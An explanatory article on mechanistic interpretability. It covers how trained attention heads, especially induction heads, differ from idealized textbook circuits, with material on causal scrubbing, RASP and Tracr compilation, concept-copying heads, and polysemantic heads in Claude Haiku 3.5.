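# Why trained neural network circuits do more than the algorithm they implement

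## Circuits, features and the textbook induction head

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally, and how. The network is made up of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. A large language model has billions of them, and no programmer picks their values. In a few cases, researchers have found a small part of a network that carries out a recognizable algorithm, simple enough to write down in a line or two. The trained part almost never looks like what a programmer would have written. It may have connections that seem to help nothing, or it may also serve some other task. We need a description of both the trained part and the clean version to explain how far they differ and why.

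The basic vocabulary comes from work on vision. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation, and the activations in a layer together form a vector. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of those vectors. The direction may coincide with one neuron or combine many. A *component* is a part built into the architecture, such as a neuron, and a *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task.

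One circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Once Olah and colleagues understood this rule, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. Such a handmade version is an *idealized implementation*, the simplest set of weights or program that carries out the algorithm and nothing else. The original neurons also had many smaller weights that the researchers did not understand. Language models pose the same problem, though they use a different architecture, the transformer.

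### The residual stream and virtual weights

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while the neurons in MLP layers work on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a shared channel that every component reads from by one matrix multiplication and writes to by another. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a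 higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that read from it and write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below and the layers above each contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Whatever a layer writes also stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons mainly clear out old information in this way. Components with unrelated functions end up sharing dimensions through superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

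The residual stream also has no preferred coordinates. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. This argument doesn't apply to neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

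Since everything between a write and a later read is addition, one can calculate the direct connection between any two layers, however many others lie between them, if one ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step before each layer. If the earlier layer writes with the matrix $W_O$ and the later one reads with the matrix $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ is a matrix of *virtual weights*, which give how strongly each output of the earlier layer feeds each input of the later one. For a single pair of neurons, the product is one number. If the earlier neuron writes along (2, 1) and the later one reads along (3, −1), the virtual weight is 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5. It would be zero only if the two directions were at right angles. Training changes this number only by adjusting the two directions, each of which also affects the virtual weights of many other pairs.

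### What an attention head computes

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head takes information from source positions and writes it at a destination position. Four matrices define it: query, key, value and output ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$). For a destination $i$ and a source $j$, with stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the head forms a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$ and takes their dot product as a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one over all the sources. The output is

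$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The four matrices always appear in pairs. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the core of what Elhage and colleagues call the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the core of the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head copies from there and how it writes it. Researchers can study the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the head's output becomes a linear function of its input.

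Splitting a head's work between the QK and OV circuits has side effects. If one head in a model with a single attention layer raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit depends only on the source token ("keep") and the destination token ("in" or "at"), and the OV circuit depends only on the source and output tokens, so no part of the head can represent all three at once. Elhage and colleagues, who found many such cases, call them bugs, though probably ones whose benefit to the model outweighs the harm. They are a first example of a trained component doing more than its useful job, in this case because of the architecture.

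To find out whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it: they remove or replace its output and measure how the model's predictions change. The crudest method multiplies the output by zero; others substitute an output recorded in a different run. Removing almost any component does some damage, so researchers need a baseline. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, for example, counts only the damage beyond that caused by removing a random set of neurons of the same size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that when one head serves several functions, removing it disturbs all of them together, so the experimenter learns that the head is important but not what it does.

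### The induction head, step by step

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If B came right after A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. The rule holds for any A and B, even random tokens, so the head does not rely on a memorized table of common word pairs.

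A tokenizer may split the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name occurs once and, after some other text, the tokens "D" and "urs" occur again. The idealized circuit uses two heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it. At "ley" it attends to "urs" and writes an encoding of "urs" into the stream. The vector at "ley" now holds two items in separate subspaces: the identity of the token itself, and a mark that amounts to "preceded by urs".
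2. The same head marks every other position by the same rule. Both occurrences of "urs", for example, carry a mark for "D".
3. In the later layer, at the second "urs", the induction head forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from the marks, and not from the tokens. Only the key at "ley" matches "urs", so nearly all the attention goes there.
4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to. The logit of "ley" goes up.

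The marks sit one place after the earlier "urs", so the induction head's match lands on the token that came next, whereas comparing tokens with tokens would land on the earlier "urs" itself. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement *K-composition*, because the later head builds its keys from the output of an earlier one. A model with one attention layer cannot do this, since it has no earlier head to write the marks. When nothing in the text matches, the induction head attends to the first token and copies almost nothing.

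Virtual weights give an exact definition of the ideal head. Let $E$ be the embedding, $U$ the unembedding and $P$ the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head, and let $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ be the two products for the induction head. Multiplying along the path gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first, $E^T W_{QK} P E$, holds the score of each current token against each mark. The second, $U W_{OV} E$, holds the effect of each attended token on each logit. In the ideal head both are multiples of the identity matrix, so a token matches and promotes only itself. Any nonzero entry off the diagonal is not part of the algorithm. The marks must also have no effect through the OV circuit, or the head would promote "urs" along with "ley".

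No head of ordinary size can fully meet that standard. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the head that produces it has perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions. A table produced through 64 dimensions has rank at most 64, so it cannot equal the identity matrix, which has rank 50,000. The unwanted entries can be too small to change the prediction, but they cannot all be zero if the head is to work for every token.

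Olsson and colleagues instead define an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the attended token's probability. Trained heads do this to varying degrees, and a head can pass the test without the textbook weights. Some draw on more than one earlier head, for example.

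### Programs compiled into weights

A second way to pin down the ideal is to write the algorithm as a program and convert the program into weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for this purpose, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which has only operations that a transformer can perform. A RASP program works on sequences as long as the input. Elementwise operations change each entry on its own, as an MLP layer does. The operation `select` compares two sequences and gives a true or false answer for each pair of positions, which corresponds to an attention pattern. The operation `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, which corresponds to the rest of the head. With selection restricted to earlier positions, as in a language model, the induction circuit takes two lines:

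```
mark = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next = aggregate(select(mark, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line is the previous-token head and the second is the induction head.

Some trained networks do contain this program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted essentially the same two steps from a small transformer that they had trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. Their method rewrites the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP, treating layer normalization as a linear step. It then deletes and simplifies lines as long as the program still gives the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs. For a model with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The initial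 count includes every path through the network that the architecture allows, and many of those paths may contribute almost nothing. But because the program can differ from the network on up to 10% of inputs, the deleted paths could still matter on some of them.

The method also worked only on networks that could handle strings longer than those they were trained on. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where some model could do this, and on 9 of 14 artificial languages.

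Under ordinary training, a network can learn to solve a task without learning the solution a programmer would write. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each network the number of layers and heads that their RASP program for the task required. The best networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks. The learned attention patterns strongly resembled the program's in two tasks, counting tokens and reversing a string, and even the reversing network seemed to compute the string's length in its own way. On sorting, networks with one layer did about as well as networks with the two layers the program required. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the program's attention patterns. On the three harder tasks where they tried this, the networks learned patterns similar to the program's and kept their accuracy above 99%. At this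 small scale, then, the networks could learn the program's solution, but ordinary training did not particularly favor it.

Weiss and colleagues did not produce actual weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) added that step in *Tracr*, which presents a compiler of the same name. The compiler produces a *compiled transformer*, a standard transformer (without layer normalization) whose weights come from a program instead of from training. It first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each operation separately into an attention head or a block of neurons, using a library of hand-built parts, assigns these to layers and assembles the matrices. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network, so the virtual weight between two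 components that share no variable is exactly zero.

One of the examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. A single MLP layer computes whether the token is an "x", a single attention head computes the fraction, and the other layers do nothing. Tracr makes the stream as wide as the program requires, so the model isn't short of dimensions the way a real induction head is. Compiled models like this are the clearest case of an idealized implementation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes their architecture as minimal, with only the components that the program needs.

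The compiled models also use more dimensions than they need, and Lindner and colleagues tested what happens when fewer are available. They froze the compiled weights and trained one additional matrix, which compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions wherever a layer reads or writes. The "x"-counting model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter to the task mostly kept their own dimensions, the unused input tokens disappeared, and other variables shared dimensions, in directions that were not at right angles.

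Compressing a sorting program gave a stranger result. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean the same direction). The original uses a separate dimension for each position a token could take in the sorted list, while the compressed model appeared to store that position as a number along a single dimension. Training produced a different representation of the same quantity even though the network began as a compiled program and only one matrix was free to change.

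The 85 models in *InterpBench* (2024) fall between compiled and trained networks. Researchers trained them to follow Tracr's circuits but gave them spare heads outside the circuit. Such models are used to test interpretability methods against a known answer.

### Polysemantic components and two senses of drift

It is usually easy to say what each component of a compiled transformer is for, but this is harder in a trained network. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite it strongly and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. A component that serves several unrelated features or functions is *polysemantic*. One that serves a single feature or function is *monosemantic*, or "pure" in the terms of Olah and colleagues.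 Both words apply to attention heads as well as neurons. Polysemantic components cause trouble partly because the possible connections between them multiply. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

This definition covers only neurons that respond to unrelated things. Another neuron in the same network responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, and Olah and colleagues do not call it polysemantic, because both are dog heads. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can also depend on which concepts the researcher has in mind. A network can compute the product of two numbers x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y, because (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. A researcher who tests only for x and for y will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic, although each tracks a single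 quantity, either x + y or x − y. Polysemanticity is an observation about components, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

The phrase "polysemantic drift" has no settled technical meaning. It can refer to the gap at the end of training between a component and its idealized implementation, caused by added functions. It can also refer to a component gaining, losing or exchanging functions during training. Measuring the gap requires an ideal to compare with, while measuring the change requires only earlier copies of the same network. Neither implies the other. A head might take on two functions early and keep both, which leaves a wide gap but no later change. Neurons might also keep exchanging functions while the average number of functions per neuron stays the same.

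The nearest established term is *representational drift*, which neuroscientists use when the neurons that carry some information change while the animal's behavior does not. Wilam measured a similar change in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam tracked the 5% of neurons that respond to it most. All 169 sets were still changing at the last checkpoint, after two trillion tokens of training. For 16 of the elements, the grammar fixes what comes next at certain points, and the model's prediction error at those points reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training. Wilam's study follows a function as it moves between neurons, which can happen without any neuron serving more functions than before.

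The gap between a trained circuit and its algorithm is hard to measure, partly because an algorithm can have more than one ideal implementation. Rotating the residual stream gives different weights for the same program. Tracr's sorting model and its compressed version encode the same position in two ways, and neither is obviously simpler. Elhage and colleagues also mention a second induction algorithm, which models can use if they store token positions in the residual stream. A trained head that differs from one textbook version may closely match another. Researchers have to rule out the other simple versions before counting a difference as an added function.

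## How much of a trained induction head the textbook algorithm explains

One way to test whether the textbook algorithm fully describes a trained induction head is to scramble every input to the head that the algorithm leaves out. If the description is complete, the model should predict the next token as well as before. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, turned this idea into a general method for testing explanations of neural networks in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). When its researchers applied the method to the induction heads of a small language model, the textbook algorithm did badly.

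### How causal scrubbing works

The model has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They ran the model on web text but scored its predictions only after tokens for which earlier repetition tends to help more than common word pairs alone. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the heads perform induction.

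Causal scrubbing works by *resampling*. The researchers paired each text with another picked at random. To test the claim that some input to a head doesn't matter, they computed that input from the other text and everything else from the original. The replacement is an activation of the kind the model normally produces, but it holds no information about the original text.

The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explains why it is better to replace a component's output with its output on a different text than with zeros or an average. Zeros and averages can put the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, where its performance may get better or worse for no meaningful reason. They can also hide a component's importance. Suppose a model has a backup module that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Setting the main module's output to zero would activate the backup and make the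 main module look useless, while using its output from a different text would leave the backup off, and performance would drop.

The measure of performance was the log loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads ran entirely on the other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is what the two heads contribute at these tokens. For an explanation that leaves the model with a loss of $L$ after scrambling, the researchers reported the percentage of this difference that it restores:

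$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

The appendix describes the percentage of loss recovered as an aid for comparing losses that means little as a fraction. It can go above 100% or below zero, and an explanation that recovers 35% of the loss has not explained 35% of what the heads compute. The percentage also depends on the baseline. In the same project, the researchers explained a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, and they set 0% at the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. One explanation recovered 72% on that scale but left the model with a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 a model would get by giving every input the same probability.

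### The textbook algorithm and its refinements

The textbook algorithm makes three claims about what feeds an induction head. The queries and the values come only from the token embeddings, and the keys come only from the previous-token head, which always looks one position back. Imposing each claim separately recovered 51% of the loss for the queries, 79% for the keys and 90% for the values. Imposing all three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The separate shortfalls add up to 80 percentage points, but the joint shortfall is 65, so the gap can't be divided neatly among the three inputs.

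The researchers then let more information through, one kind at a time.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook algorithm | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs the previous-token head and three same-token heads normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
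| More specific version: same-token heads see only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain came from a change in how the model encodes a token. First-layer heads often attend partly to the token at their own position, so each embedding has a fairly predictable addition by the time the second layer reads the residual stream. The induction heads have probably learned to read this altered version. The researchers let these additions through but took the attention weights from the other text, so the first-layer heads couldn't adapt to the context. This raised the recovered loss from 35% to 62%. The gain doesn't require the induction heads to have a new function, since they can still be matching and copying the same tokens in a slightly different encoding.

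The next refinement does change the algorithm. The textbook head matches one token, but these heads also use the two tokens before it. In the "Dursley" example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. The researchers tried different sets of positions, and the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect. With these three tokens, the explanation recovered 76%.

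Part of the remaining gap came from the test itself. Two first-layer heads, and to a lesser extent a third, attend to all copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to every "Democratic" so far. The copies have the same embedding, and this model keeps position information out of the values, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. The scrambling gave these heads attention weights from another text, which fall on the wrong tokens, so it damaged their output even though they were doing something simple. When the researchers let the three heads and the previous-token head run normally, they recovered 91%.

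That version of the explanation specifies almost nothing about what the four heads do. To get a more specific one, the researchers split each same-token head's output into what it would have been if the head attended only to the current token, and the remainder. They scrambled the remainder and returned the previous-token head to its average behavior. This recovered 86%, which Redwood Research gives as its main result.

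Even the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. When the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". At full stops, it often attends to the current token more than usual. A crude rule that separates typical positions from a few kinds of exception brought the total to 89%.

Elhage and colleagues later found a similar extra input in their own two-layer model by reading the weights. They had first reported that its induction heads depend on a single head in the first layer. To measure how much one head feeds into another, they multiplied the heads' matrices and took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To save time, their code moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the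 norm. The corrected calculation showed that two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The textbook rule doesn't specify which earlier occurrence to use when a token has appeared several times, which is common in ordinary text. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads prefer the token that followed the last occurrence, while others prefer the token that followed the first. Some heads use the tokens before each occurrence to pick out a successor that predicts what comes next.

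A high score would not have shown that the heads only do induction. The researchers had chosen tokens where induction is useful, and they recovered less of the loss when they scored all tokens. The appendix also describes a neuron that stores two features in superposition. An explanation can name both features and treat the interference between them as noise. Scrambling then replaces each example's interference with interference from a random example, and the average loss stays about the same. An explanation of a component with two functions can therefore get a nearly perfect score this way. Redwood Research describes another way an incomplete explanation can score too well. If a model has a second circuit that counteracts the first, an explanation that leaves out the second can overstate how much the first contributes.

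### Two definitions of an induction head

The textbook algorithm defines an induction head *mechanistically*, by its parts and what passes between them. The random-token test of Olsson and colleagues defines it *behaviorally*. The behavioral definition is much easier to apply, especially in a large model, but the mechanistic one allows more predictions, such as what will happen to the induction head if you remove the previous-token head.

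*Some common confusion about induction heads* (Variengien, 2023) argues that writers often switch from one definition to the other. They introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, then say that induction heads may account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. But the circuit comes from a two-layer model, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads identified by their scores. The textbook mechanism is already incomplete in the two-layer model, so it would be optimistic to assume that it explains a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model just because that head does well on random tokens.

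Olsson and colleagues tested heads on random tokens because such text has no grammar, topic or other ordinary clues, so repetition is one of the few useful patterns left. We therefore can't learn from this test what else a head does when those clues are present. Variengien suspects that some heads process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when nothing else is available.

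Some heads that pass the test of Olsson and colleagues also act as translation heads. When a text contains the same sentence in several languages, they track the corresponding words even where the word order differs. Variengien's other example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Four of its heads score in the top 10% on both parts of the behavioral test, but their different roles in the circuit can't be inferred from these scores on random tokens. Two of them copy the correct name to the output. The other two work earlier in the circuit, and their outputs reach the name-copying heads through a further set of heads.

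The test can also miss heads that rely on context. In later experiments on GPT-2 small, Variengien and other researchers replaced the distant part of each head's input with text from a different document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores. It was unclear what those heads were doing, including whether they perform some looser kind of induction on natural text.

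### The exchange between Shlegeris and Olah

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Chris Olah disagreed about how much induction heads do beyond the textbook algorithm, in the comments under a post by Shlegeris about one-layer transformers. Shlegeris is a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*. Olah discovered induction heads and is a co-author of both papers that define them.

Olah had warned against studying a model on only one narrow kind of text. When he studied how language models do arithmetic, he at first used only arithmetic expressions and began to form a simple explanation. That explanation didn't hold on the full range of training text, where the components he thought he understood were doing other things, often as their main role. Shlegeris replied that the textbook account of induction heads had the same weakness, since these heads also do "some unspecified amount of non-induction behaviors",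 though he noted that induction is useful on a much wider range of text than most of the narrow tasks researchers study.

Olah moderately disagreed, and wrote that most induction heads are "at least primarily induction heads", perhaps with some superposition. His evidence was informal and came from looking at how the heads behave on many random examples. He also argued that Shlegeris was using the wrong kind of evidence. He gave the example of a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to respond to U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The first description was wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. He saw the Redwood refinements as corrections of this kind.

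Olah added that richer matching was no surprise. In their original paper, Elhage and colleagues had called the one-token version the minimal way to build an induction head and described heads that match further back. Redwood's account gives this some support. Before publishing, the Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote the induction-head paper to guess how much loss the textbook algorithm would recover, and the guesses were roughly right.

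Shlegeris conceded the point about evidence and agreed that the causal scrubbing results were probably not about how many functions a head has. He still held that the textbook account is too simple. In a later review of *Causal Scrubbing*, he wrote that the results had shown induction heads are "not the simple circuit which many people claimed", and that such results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research. But he had come to doubt his own reading of the percentages. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he did not know how to interpret much lower scores.

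The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The scrubbing experiments are good evidence that attention in one small model's induction heads depends on more information than the textbook algorithm uses. Most of that information helps the heads match patterns, so it is weak evidence that they also have unrelated functions. Olah's inspection of random examples does address that possibility, but he published no count of how often the heads were doing something else. He also allowed that induction heads might be slightly polysemantic, with one strong main function, which he considers hard to distinguish from being monosemantic. He thinks a mostly monosemantic head is good enough for studying circuits, because its other functions would interfere only mildly.

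### Copying words instead of tokens

Both the textbook algorithm and its refinements copy one token at a time. That doesn't work well for translation, where a word and its translation may split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for heads that copy whole words. They studied four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

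Their test uses words and names that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again with a final "w". They also made a corrupted prompt by replacing the first half with unrelated tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. If this raised the probability of "ax", which comes two tokens later, the head had probably carried the whole word rather than just its first token. The average increase over 1,024 words and names is the head's *concept copying* score. For the *token copying* score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

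The two scores mostly identified different heads and were not correlated. When the model is about to copy a word, the token heads attend to the word's next token, as in the textbook algorithm. The concept heads attend to the word's last token, where earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names. Carrying several arbitrary tokens at once therefore doesn't fully explain what the concept heads do.

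Feucht and colleagues then removed each set of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list from it, such as translations or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens but not its ability to do tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either set of heads can do it. The objections to averages in the Redwood appendix apply here, but general disruption would not easily explain why removing the two sets damages different tasks. The two other newer models behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9b, the effect of removing the token heads was less clear.

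Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it normally repeats exactly. Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. The researchers also took the outputs of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The concept heads therefore seem to copy something close to a word's meaning, which later parts of the model express in whatever language the task requires.

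The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] can still describe both token heads and concept heads if B can be a whole word as well as a token. But the textbook weights, which match and promote individual tokens, describe only the token heads. Random tokens rarely form words, so they are a poor way to look for concept heads.

The two kinds of head overlap. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends to the ends of words, and in OLMo-2-7b some of the leading concept heads copied tokens earlier in training. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. If they are right, such a head has one function that the scores divide in two, like the neuron in Olah's example that responds to floppy ears. It could also have two functions, and we can't tell which from the copying scores alone.

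## When one attention head does several unrelated jobs

To decide whether a head has one broad function or several, researchers can look for a single rule that describes where it attends and what it writes without listing cases. If the rule predicts what the head does on ordinary text that researchers didn't use to devise the rule, the head is monosemantic, and narrower descriptions of it were incomplete. If every accurate description is a list of unrelated cases, the head is polysemantic.

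A rule as vague as "attends to whatever is relevant" fits any head and would make every head in a model monosemantic. Researchers therefore also check whether the head processes the different cases in the same way internally. If two kinds of input differ in the residual stream but the head's key matrix maps them to nearly the same key, the head probably has a single function. Different keys are weaker evidence for several functions, because even an ideal induction head, which has only one function, needs a different key for every token it can match.

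The usual evidence for a head's role doesn't show whether the head has several functions or one broad one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, lists three common grounds for assigning a role: removing the component damages a behavior, its activation encodes information about the task, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. A head with five functions could meet all three conditions for each of them, but so could a head with one broad function that researchers had observed in five forms. Circuits that look different can also share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits extracted from inputs in different frequency bands. In one of the models, Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the core that the circuits shared.

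### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that shows where an attention head attends across a wide range of text. The researchers used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, their employer.

The tool can also break down an attention score. A separately trained network approximates each vector in the residual stream as a sum of features. If the destination vector is $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and the source vector is $x_j = \sum_b v_b$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

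$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} u_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, v_b.$$

The largest terms show which features at the two positions made the head attend. A similar calculation for the OV circuit shows what the head copied.

The first head is an induction head that works on poetry. Sometimes it performs ordinary induction, but at the end of a line it also attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" has not appeared before. The largest pair of features joins an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in a textbook induction head. The rule is still [A][B] … [A] → [B], except that the two A's only need to rhyme. Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". A single function still explains each of these heads, but it is broader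 than matching identical tokens.

The second head looks polysemantic. In earlier work on how the model breaks lines, Anthropic researchers had found that this early-layer head helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues saw it do two other things. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviors covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

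When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, which hadn't shown up in the attention patterns or the pairs of features. The cutoff makes it harder to treat the years and the split words as one job, even though the head links a later piece to an earlier one in both cases. A general rule for joining pieces would have no obvious reason to stop at 1986, and it wouldn't cover the line breaks.

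To check that the head itself distinguishes the three behaviors, the researchers collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the behaviors formed separate clusters.

Clusters like these can suggest that a head has several functions but can't prove it. Two clusters may look far apart only because they differ along a direction that has no effect on the head's attention scores. PCA can also miss a real separation between behaviors if it lies along directions that PCA leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to generate hypotheses. They propose, but did not carry out, a more direct test, which is to find weights for three heads that each perform one behavior and check that together they reproduce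 the original head's output.

The third head shows why a lack of clusters is also hard to interpret. In earlier work, it had picked out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it is most active are multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. The researchers found it active in several other settings, including sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, yet the features that made it attend were completely different in each setting.

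Luger and colleagues then took the feature for "correct answer", multiplied it by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other contexts. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. The same was true of the queries. When they did this with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features were about years.

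Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, finding and copying the content the model is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Relevant content" is close to a rule so vague that it could fit almost anything. The evidence from the key matrix makes this interpretation more than a choice of words.

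The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, and seems to avoid pairs that belong together. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights cause this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (after subtracting the average over all countries or cities), but the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47. For cities in other countries, the query-key similarity is about zero.

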